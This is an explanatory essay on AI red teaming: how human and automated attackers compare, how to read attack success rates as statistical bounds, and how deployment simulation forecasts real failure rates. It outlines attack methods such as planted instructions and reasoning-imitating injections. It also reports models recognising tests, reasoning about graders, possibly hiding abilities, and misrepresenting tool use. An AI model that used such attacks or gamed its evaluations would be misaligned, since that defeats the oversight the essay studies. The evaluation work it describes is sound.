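Programs seem to have done better than people in a much larger set of attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public website with security challenges. Many of the 30 challenges resemble the shop's problem, in that a language model holds a secret string and the user has to get the model to reveal it.

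The researchers counted one user's work on one challenge as one case. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The automation was usually a script that the user wrote or adapted, which is different from a language model that plans its own conversations.

Users chose whether to automate, so the two groups probably differed in skill and determination as well as in method. Those who wrote scripts could program and were willing to put in the time, while many others were only trying it out. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. A visitor who sent three messages and left counts as a failure of the manual approach.

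The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to this problem. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to sort the less obvious ones. The number of requests was therefore part of how they defined automation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so much of the advantage of automation may come from making more attempts.

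The difficulty of the challenges is a less likely explanation. Users who automated had a higher success rate than those who didn't on 25 of the 30 challenges, although only a handful of people used automation on many of these.

More than half of the "automated" cases also involved manual work. Of the 347 cases, 160 were purely automated, with a success rate of 76.9%, and 187 mixed scripts with manual sessions, with a success rate of 63.1%. The mixed cases probably include many challenges on which manual attempts had already failed, because people who solved a challenge quickly by hand had no reason to write a script. The lower rate therefore does not mean that human involvement reduced success.

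Mulla and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their timings. Successful manual users took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those who automated, but people rarely had a reason to automate easy challenges. In one case, a script succeeded on its 614th request, long after most people would have given up. In another, a person found an indirect way of asking and needed only 12 requests.

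Language models can now carry out attacks without a user writing the script. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* cites AIRTBench, a set of 70 challenges on which the best models solved up to 61%. On difficult challenges, they were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators. This measures speed and cost, so it does not show which side would find more failures with unlimited time.

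### The 2026 comparison

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that an automated attacker had done much better than people at finding failures. *GPT-Red* describes how OpenAI trained the attacker by having it compete against a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for making a defender fail, and the defenders for resisting while still completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger attacks.

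OpenAI then recreated the scenarios of an earlier public competition in agent hijacking, with GPT-5.1 as the target model. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and people on 13%. The scenarios differed from those GPT-Red was trained on.

This gap is far bigger than the one in the 29-scenario comparison, and it goes the other way. One likely reason is training. The 2025 search program used a general-purpose model with instructions, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. In a separate test on ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-Red also beat a GPT-5.5 instructed to attack.

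The choice of target may also have favored GPT-Red. By the end of its training, it could break nearly all the models OpenAI had trained it against, up to and including GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.1 was a relatively easy target. People had no comparable practice against OpenAI's internal models. The announcement also doesn't give the number of attempts for either side, and the earlier comparisons show how much that number can affect the results.

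GPT-Red shows that a trained program can greatly outperform people at planting instructions in files. The 84% should not be carried over to conversation, because planting an instruction usually takes one text that works when the agent reads it, while an attacker in conversation has to keep a plan going over many turns and deal with refusals.

### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

The programs in these studies used very different language models, so it is hard to generalize about what automated attackers can do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the choice of model matters. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that the models would not refuse to attack, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker used Crescendo and three single-message methods on 50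 HarmBench goals, with up to 25 attempts per goal.

General ability was measured by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. For a given attacker, success fell as the target's score rose, and fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores, probably because of heavier safety training.

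To describe the pattern, Panfilov and colleagues convert each score p to logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is then

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and, for the median target model,

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker exactly as capable as its target has a gap of zero, which gives a success rate of about 31%.

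Panfilov and colleagues use this equation to forecast how often people will succeed, assuming that a human tester would score 89.8% on the exam. The predicted success rate is about 64% against a target that scores 80%, but 11% against one that scores 95%. On this view, people will find fewer failures as models improve, and developers will have to rely on automated attackers that improve along with the models.

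The forecast treats a person as a language model with a certain exam score and a fixed set of four methods. Panfilov and colleagues recognise that people are less predictable. A tester who discovers a trick on one goal can use it on all the others, and can also invent an approach outside the four methods. Exam scores are also an imperfect measure of attacking skill. Attackers' success correlated more closely with the social-science parts of the exam than with the scientific and technical parts, perhaps because persuasion and social science both draw on an understanding of how people think.

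Specialised training can also outweigh general ability, so exam scores can fail to predict how well an attacker does. The attacker that Feng and colleagues trained for SEMA has only 8 billion parameters, yet it averaged 80.1% success across three target models on AdvBench goals, with one attempt at each goal.

People can use stronger models too. One of the testers in the 2024 study had another chatbot write fake scholarly articles to support the attack, so the study's human success rate included some help from a machine. As such help becomes routine, studies that compare people with programs will increasingly be comparing programs directed by a person with programs that run alone.

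Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues in which the most capable language-model attackers performed about as well as experienced human red teamers. But none of the comparisons above gave people and a current multi-turn attacker the same goals, the same recent target model and the same judge, so we don't yet know which finds more failures in conversation. For planted instructions, a program trained at great expense clearly outperforms people on at least one model, while a large crowd has outperformed a single run of an untrained program.

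### Do they find the same failures?

Two attackers with the same success rate can expose different weaknesses. Suppose hired testers obtain codes 1 to 6 of the shop's ten codes, and a program obtains codes 4 to 9. Each has a success rate of 60%, but they have only three codes in common, so together they obtain 90%. If both had obtained codes 1 to 6, the combined rate would have been only 60%.

The 2024 results suggest that people and programs found only partly the same failures. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than the open circuit-breaker model did, but people succeeded more often against CYGNET (70.4% versus 51.7%). A developer who chose between the two defences using automated results would have picked the one that people defeated more often. The programs also did worse than people on goals involving harassment and bullying.

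The testers' comments help to explain this. Several worked out what triggered a particular defence and changed their approach to avoid it. One relied on a favourite tactic against CYGNET, found it almost useless against LAT, and came up with another that worked. The six programs ran with their standard settings and did not adjust to the defence in this way.

Automated attackers also differ from one another in which goals they achieve. Against DERTA, the best of the six programs succeeded on 35.0% of goals and all six together on 68.3%, so nearly half of the combined successes were on goals that the best program had missed. Some of the apparent difference between people and programs may therefore come from comparing one method with several.

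People and automated methods also tend to miss different attacks. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people seldom discover the strange strings of characters that an algorithm can find with access to a model's internals. They also name multi-turn attacks and splitting a request into pieces as strategies that people found first and that automated methods did not naturally produce. Once known, such strategies often work on many models, and developers can build them into programs, as happened with Crescendo.

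In November 2024, OpenAI wrote in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that automated red teamers tended to repeat known strategies or produce new ones that did not work. This is no longer true of the best ones. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI then trained later models to resist it, and the success rate fell below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

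Programs may also have an advantage in specialist knowledge. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues asked their testers to recover biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found the 30-minute limit too short, so the researchers removed it, and the testers spent 240 hours on 43 questions. Their success rate was still 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six programs combined, but lower than in any of the HarmBench tests. Current language models contain far more biological knowledge than these testers had, and could use it when attacking.

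People are still useful for learning what determined outsiders would do. NIST, the US standards institute, argues that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to particular targets, and that competitions between human red teamers reproduce this better. Competitions also bring in hundreds of people with different habits, which a company's small team cannot match.

In the 29 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues compared, people in the competition broke all 29 between them, while the program missed nine. Because people missed none, the comparison cannot show whether the program would have found failures that they missed. A harder set of scenarios could show this if the results listed which ones each side broke.

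## When is an attack success rate a lower bound, and on what?

A single attacker's success rate can be a lower bound on the worst case, but it can't be treated as the worst case itself, because people and programs reach very different success rates against the same model.

### Why the bound holds

Let v(g, a) be the true probability that attacker a achieves goal g within the stated budget and level of access. Over a list of N goals, that attacker's true success rate is

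V(a) = (v(1, a) + v(2, a) + … + v(N, a)) / N

The worst-case failure rate W is the same average with m(g), the highest probability that any permitted attacker could reach, in place of v(g, a). No permitted attacker can exceed m(g) on any goal, so none can exceed the average either:

V(a) ≤ W

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define the worst case for image classifiers in the same way. They take the most damaging permitted change to each image and average over the images. They add that this average usually can't be computed exactly, so testers have to approximate it with the attacks they have. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, draw the same conclusion for language models, that the worst behaviour a test uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible.

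The measured attack success rate (ASR) estimates V(a), but it can be too high by chance. The tester therefore needs a lower confidence limit, a number calculated to fall at or below V(a) in at least 95% of repeated tests. Since V(a) cannot exceed W, the limit falls at or below W at least as often. This works for any permitted attacker, even a bad one, and requires no knowledge of the best one.

The shoe shop's attacker obtained six of the ten discount codes, a success rate of 60%. With so few codes, the 95% lower limit is about 30%, so the shop can claim a worst-case rate of at least 30%, but not at least 60%. A 60% success rate on 240 goals would give a lower limit of 54.5%.

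If the shop cares only about these ten codes, it can narrow the gap by rerunning the test on them. If the ten are a sample of the hundreds it plans to issue, it has to test more codes, because reruns cannot show whether the others are easier or harder to get.

### Twenty successes in 240 goals

In the 2024 study by Li and colleagues, six automated attacks together succeeded on 8.3% of goals against the circuit-breaker defence, or 20 of 240. The researchers calculated their error bars with the Clopper-Pearson method, which works directly from the probabilities of different numbers of successes. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the equations. For 20 successes in 240 goals and 95% confidence, they are

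- lower limit L: probability of 20 or more successes, if the true rate is L, = 2.5%
- upper limit U: probability of 20 or fewer successes, if the true rate is U, = 2.5%

The solutions are L = 5.2% and U = 12.6%. A tester who needs only a lower bound can allow the full 5% chance of error on that side, which raises L to 5.6%. The method treats the goals as a random sample from a larger population. For a fixed list of goals that differ in difficulty, the limits are somewhat wider than necessary.

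Human testers succeeded on 51.7% of the same goals against the same defence. The same calculation gives a lower limit of about 46% for their result. Both 5.6% and 46% are valid lower bounds on the success rate an attacker with enough time and skill could achieve, but 5.6% is about an eighth of 46% and too low to be informative.

The upper limit of 12.6% accounts only for chance variation in a test of these six programs. It is not the maximum rate at which the defence can fail, because human attackers succeeded at a rate about 39 percentage points above it.

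### What breaks the bound

A judge's false positives can push the measured rate above the worst-case rate, but missed successes only loosen the bound. A tester who wants a lower bound can therefore use a very strict judge without knowing how many real successes it rejects. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring. Li and colleagues describe their human success rate as a conservative lower bound because GPT-4o had to confirm the reviewers' verdicts.

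Where checking every success is too expensive, the tester can correct the rate for the judge's false positive rate (FPR) alone:

true rate ≥ (measured ASR − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

This is the usual correction for judge errors with the true positive rate set to 100%, which gives the lowest estimate. If the measured ASR is 6.7% and the FPR is 5%, the true rate is at least 1.8%. Both inputs are uncertain, so a careful tester would use a lower limit for the ASR and an upper limit for the FPR.

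A reported success rate is also no longer a lower bound if it comes from testing many attackers and picking the best. Suppose the shop tries twenty attackers, each with a 30% chance of obtaining each code. If their results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one attacker obtains six or more of the ten codes. The shop would then report at least 60% for an attacker that would get about three codes if it ran again.

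Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, explain that the best performer's result is biased upwards and that ordinary confidence intervals for it are invalid. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies the problem in programs that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the best version, gives a formula for its average size. Leaving aside errors that all the candidates share, it is

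overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates, and κ is the average highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution. The shop's twenty attackers do not really differ, so h² is 0. With σ at 14.5 percentage points and κ at 1.87, the best attacker's score overstates its true rate by about 27 points, so it would average about 57%. If half the variance came from real differences, the overstatement for the same σ would be half as large.

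The shop can avoid the problem by choosing an attacker on one set of codes and measuring its success rate on another. Zrnic and Fithian offer a correction that gives a valid interval for the winner without new data. A cruder method divides the permitted chance of error by the number of attackers. The best single program in the circuit-breaker test succeeded on 13 of 240 goals, or 5.4%. Its lower limit is 3.2% if the tester ignores the selection and 2.5% if the tester divides the permitted chance of error by six.

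The combined rate of 8.3% needs no such correction, because it doesn't involve choosing the program with the highest rate. It describes a single attacker who can run all six programs on every goal, so it is a valid bound only for a budget that covers all six. If each program had a 1.5% chance of success on every goal and their results were independent, the six together would succeed on 8.7% of goals, while an attacker who could run only one would succeed on 1.5%.

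The attacker must also have no more access than the people the bound is meant to describe. Two of the six programs used the model's internal workings, so the 8.3% is not strictly a bound for chat users. Access also affected the result for CYGNET, the closed commercial model in the same study. Its chat page ended a conversation when the defence detected harmful content, but the programming interface let testers continue. Testers succeeded on 70.4% of goals before the defence triggered, and counting what came afterwards raised this to 77.5%. Li and colleagues reported 70.4% because that was the figure relevant to a chat user.

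Finally, the bound applies to the goals in the test. Of the 240 goals, 54 concern misinformation, 53 illegal activities, 52 cybercrime, 42 chemical or biological harm, 21 harassment and 18 other harms. If twenty successes were all about misinformation, they would provide no positive lower bound for chemical or biological harm. A developer who cares mostly about weapons has to calculate a separate bound from those 42 goals, and it will be less precise. Some goals may also be harmless, as Chouldechova and colleagues found in the list of 160 requests, and a success on one of those isn't a failure of the model.

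### Finding no failures

Suppose an attacker fails on all 240 goals. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for zero successes in n goals is

U = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

which is 1.5% for n = 240. This limits the success rate of that attacker under that budget. It does not limit W, because W can be any amount higher than V(a).

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences try to stop planted instructions by making the user's own task clearer to the model. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while a program that adapted its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, which was trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The low figures may have been accurate for the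 attacks that produced them, but it was a mistake to treat them as measurements of how well the defences resist attacks in general.

An older paper on software testing, Bertolino and Strigini's *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, likewise states that no test short of trying every input can prove that a program has no faults. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, for which a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker that searches for failures has a much better chance, but when it finds none, the tester cannot tell whether there was nothing to find or the search was too weak.

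A model might also behave better under test than in use. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour give a lower bound on what a model can do, but give an upper bound only if the model cooperates. A model that has an ability can respond exactly like one that lacks it. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because it didn't show a dangerous ability therefore has to assume that the model wasn't hiding it.

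Testers can at least check whether their attacker can find a known weakness. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting one in a copy of the defended system that is otherwise as similar as possible to the original. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure against the original is very weak evidence that the original is secure. The shop could make a copy of its assistant that gives the staff code to anyone who mentions working weekends in the warehouse, and see whether the attacker discovers this. An attacker that passes the test could still miss a different kind of weakness.

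Another option is to give the attacker far more access than any real attacker would have. Che and colleagues did this with "tampering" attacks, which change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal activity. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They applied eight methods for removing that knowledge, and the most successful lowered the score to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best of five attacks that changed only the input raised the score to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

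The 66% isn't a lower bound on what someone in a chat window could achieve, because that person can't change the weights. But it shows that the model still held the knowledge and that the 28% was weak evidence of its removal. Che and colleagues found that retraining a model on a few examples generally recovered more than the best input attacks did, so they suggest using such tampering attacks as a conservative estimate of what future prompts could achieve. This pattern isn't guaranteed to hold, and a new prompt could still do better than the tampering attacks in the test.

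An upper bound on the failure rate requires a proof that covers every permitted conversation. If a model has at least probability p of staying safe on each turn, whatever came before, it has at least probability p^k of staying safe for k turns. With p = 99%, the failure rate is at most 9.6% over ten turns and 39.5% over fifty. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) divides conversations into types and tracks how they move between them, which can guarantee a level of safety about twice as high as multiplication does. In its experiments, six language models were safer than the guarantees required. But such a guarantee applies only where the single-turn guarantee does. Carlini and colleagues similarly point out that a proof about an image classifier usually covers only a specific set of images and small changes to them.

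### Why the rate does not bound failures in ordinary use

V(a) ≤ W holds because the worst case includes every permitted attacker. Ordinary use contains whatever conversations people have, and few or none of these may resemble the attacker's.

Let w be the share of real conversations that resemble the attacker's. The people in them would have to want the same things, in about the same proportions, and pursue them with about the same skill. If V is the attacker's success rate per conversation and r is the failure rate in all other conversations, the ordinary-use failure rate is

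F = w × V + (1 − w) × r

Since r cannot be negative, F is at least w × V. If one real conversation in a million resembles the attacker's and V is 60%, the lower bound on the ordinary-use rate is 6 in ten million.

The success rate and the lower bound must use the same unit, here a single conversation. The shop's 60% is the share of codes that the attacker obtained with three conversations for each. It obtained only three of the ten codes in the first conversation for each, so V for a single conversation is 30% and the lower bound falls to 3 in ten million. With 100,000 conversations a month, the shop would lose at least one code about every 33 months, on average.

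The shop actually loses five codes a month, or 500 in ten million conversations. The lower bound is correct, but nearly all the losses come from customers who ask clumsily and sometimes succeed. The attacker's success rate provides no information about r, which depends on how the assistant handles those requests. It also provides no information about failures that were never among the attacker's goals, such as giving a customer the wrong return deadline.

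In practice, the shop doesn't know w. It could be zero, so without further evidence the lower bound on F is also zero, whether the ASR is 6% or 60%. A better bound requires data about real conversations.

The distinction between looking for failures and measuring reliability predates language models. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) contrasts "debug testing", which looks for faults so that programmers can fix them, with "operational testing", which draws inputs in the proportions expected in real use. Debug testing may find more faults, but it doesn't give a defensible estimate of the program's reliability. The method that finds the most failures may also leave the program less reliable than another method would, if those failures almost never occur in use. Operational testing avoids this problem only if the testers have the proportions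 right.

A search for failures can give a lower bound on how often they occur if the tester knows the probability of each failure found. Nazeri and colleagues do this for a fixed prompt. Their program steers the model towards harmful replies, then adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to the harmful replies found. The total is a lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply to that prompt, however biased the search was, because any harmful replies the program missed could only increase the total.

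The equivalent for an automated attacker would be the probability that a real customer writes each of its messages. A language model outputs a probability for its next word, but no one has such a figure for customers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also estimate the chance of rare outputs for a fixed input. They note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

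### When the worst case is the right quantity

Someone could accept all this and still argue that ordinary use is the wrong concern. Malicious users don't choose their messages at random, and w doesn't stay fixed, because other people can copy a successful attack. Yang and colleagues point out that even a one-in-a-billion failure could still occur many times if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously.

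For severe harms, such as help with a weapon, this reply is largely right, because a single success may be enough. Nasr and colleagues likewise think testers should measure defences against the strongest possible attacker. Li and colleagues add that a real attacker usually wants only a few things and can spend much longer on them than their testers could.

A low ASR is less reassuring if the goal is to estimate the worst-case rate, which may be many times higher. Expected harm also depends on how many people try, what they want and whether the model's answer would work. An answer can count as a success on HarmBench without being usable, so a developer worried about disasters would also need experts to check what the attacker obtained.

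Even a very loose lower bound can justify action. Suppose fifty people each pick one of the 240 goals at random and run the six programs from the circuit-breaker test on it. At the lower limit of 5.6%, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them succeeds. If one success would be unacceptable, the developer has reason to delay the release, even without knowing that people could reach 51.7%. If the programs had found nothing, the developer would not have had a comparable reason to release the model.

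## Can attack results predict failures in ordinary use?

An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't give a useful minimum for the ordinary-use failure rate unless the tester knows how many real conversations resemble the attacker's. It might still predict that rate. For example, if attacks succeed twice as often against a new model as against the old one, a developer might expect ordinary users to see more failures too. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked a prediction of this kind against real traffic while testing their own method, Deployment Simulation.

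### How Deployment Simulation works

The method uses past conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after removing information that could identify the user. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grader measures the share in the new model's real conversations.

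Before replacing its assistant, the shoe shop could cut off each of last month's conversations after a customer's message and have the new assistant answer. Because the messages come from real customers, the shop would not have to guess how often customers ask for a discount code.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out corporate accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

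The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before the release.

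### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Some errors were much larger. The largest for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

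To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Because the users' messages came from the same period, any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from differences between the test setup and the live product. These differences explained most of the large errors, and changes in what users asked between releases mattered less. With a perfect copy of the live setup, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

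The close match between forecast and outcome does not show that the grader was right. If it mislabeled sarcasm as harassment, it would make the same error before and after the release, and the two rates could still agree.

### Do hard prompts predict real failures?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. This comparison is the most direct evidence on whether adversarially chosen tests predict failures in ordinary use.

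The first test was whether each method could predict if a type of disallowed content would become more or less common with the next model. Across nine types of content and three model changes, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%), which is about chance. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

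Thirteen cases are not many, and only four come from the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation was right about all four and the challenging prompts about two. The two methods gave different answers in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right in all five.

Three of those five cases concerned extremism, where every model had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on the challenging prompts. The test could not show a change in either direction, and the researchers counted this as a wrong answer. Part of the poor result therefore comes from prompts that had become too easy. Without extremism, the challenging prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and the simulation in 9 of 10.

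In other cases, failure rates on the challenging prompts and in real traffic moved in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on challenging prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real traffic.

The second comparison was between predicted rates. A score on challenging prompts is far higher than any real rate, so Williams and colleagues converted it with a formula fitted separately to each type of content:

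log(real rate) = α × log(unsafe rate on challenging prompts) + β

They estimated α and β from the three earlier models and applied the formula to GPT-5.4. The table gives unsafe replies per 100,000. Its last column shows the previous model's rate, which is what a developer would forecast by assuming no change.

| Type of content | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Challenging prompts | Previous model's rate |
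|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

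The simulation predicted the outcomes more closely than the challenging prompts did for six of the nine types. The researchers corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmed.

The challenging prompts were especially poor predictors of failures involving non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts in this category, so the formula predicted almost none in real use, but the real rate hardly changed. The model had evidently learned to handle the hard cases in the test but still failed on others that users brought up.

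For five of the nine types, repeating the previous model's rate gave a more accurate forecast than the challenging prompts did. For the other four, the challenging prompts were closer by at most 1.3 per 100,000. On these figures, a developer who already knew the previous model's rate would have gained very little forecasting accuracy from the challenging prompts.

The simulation also had little advantage over repeating the old rate. It did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was more useful for the 11 kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, doing better on 8 of them, but a developer can't know beforehand which kinds those will be.

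Challenging prompts are fixed, so none of this directly tests an attacker that adapts during a conversation. But the prompts come from real users, and an automated attacker's conversations are probably even less like ordinary use. There is no obvious reason to expect those conversations to predict ordinary failures better.

### Can outsiders repeat the test?

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

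The researchers had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better. Old public data can therefore give a rough idea of real failure rates but is much less useful for choosing between two similar models.

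*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the check to five models. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with longer tasks and tools, such as lying about what a tool returned. WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations also had at most two user messages, so the sample is weak evidence about failures that develop over many turns.

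However, the same study found that Anthropic's Petri, an automated multi-turn test, ranked models in nearly the same order as a test on WildChat prompts. Petri holds artificial conversations with a model to draw out serious misbehaviour. For the WildChat test, Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 prompts, and an OpenAI model judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the 15 models also had published Petri scores, and the two tests ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs among them the same way.

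If this result holds up, a multi-turn test designed to provoke misbehaviour can rank models in much the same order as ordinary conversations do. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is right. A model that behaves well in ordinary chat may also behave well in Petri's extreme scenarios, or common faults such as invented facts may account for much of Petri's overall score.

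The agreement is also less informative because newer models tended to do better on both tests. Two tests that both favour newer models will agree on most pairs of models, even if a developer couldn't use either test to predict whether next month's version will fail more often than this month's. A ranking also doesn't show how often any of the models fails.

### What if the model recognises the test?

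Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test and may behave differently because of it. If the model behaves better than usual during the test, the results are a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave whole conversations to a separate run of the same model and asked whether each was a test. The model classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

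They then searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples from tests of misaligned behaviour. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. This appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of samples from the same tests. For all three measures, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

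These figures measure how often the model recognised a test, not how much its behaviour changed as a result. The traditional tests covered scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics, and none used a multi-turn jailbreak attacker.

When a model detects that it is being tested, the effect on the attack success rate depends on which cue it detected. If the cue is that the attacker's messages look suspicious, the model would be just as cautious with a real attacker who sent them, so the measured rate would still apply. If the cue is something artificial about the setup, such as an obviously invented company, the model may refuse in the test but comply with a real attacker, which would make the measured rate too low.

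Newer models may also be more likely to recognize replayed conversations as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks from the company's employees. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives more weight to a different check, in which a judge saw the original and simulated versions side by side and tried to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

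Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol in this simulation, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Stated awareness of a test therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

### One reply, and only fairly common failures

Deployment Simulation regenerates a single reply in each conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. Suppose the shop's new assistant tends to mention staff discounts whenever a customer brings up work. More customers might then ask for the staff code, but the simulation would never show this, because it stops before the customer can react.

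Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This is some evidence that leaving out the extra turns matters little for the common failures they measured. It is weaker evidence about failures that develop gradually, since those may be too rare to affect the totals.

The method can also miss very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The shop loses five codes in 100,000 conversations, which is one leak per 100,000 replies if each conversation has five replies. A simulation of 100,000 replies would have a 37% chance of finding no leak. Even a million simulated replies would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million replies.

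OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as an addition to red teaming. Ideally, a tester would search for failures and then work out how often they occur in ordinary use.

### Importance sampling

Statisticians have a standard way to do this, called importance sampling. The tester samples risky cases more often than they really occur, then gives each one less weight to make up for it. Let P be the probability of a conversation in real use and Q its probability in the test, and let f be 1 if the conversation contains a failure and 0 if it does not. Then

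E_P[f] = E_Q[f × P/Q]

The left side is the average of f over real conversations, which is the ordinary-use failure rate. The right side is an average over test conversations, with each failure multiplied by the ratio P/Q. The formula holds only if the test has some chance of producing every kind of conversation that can fail in real use.

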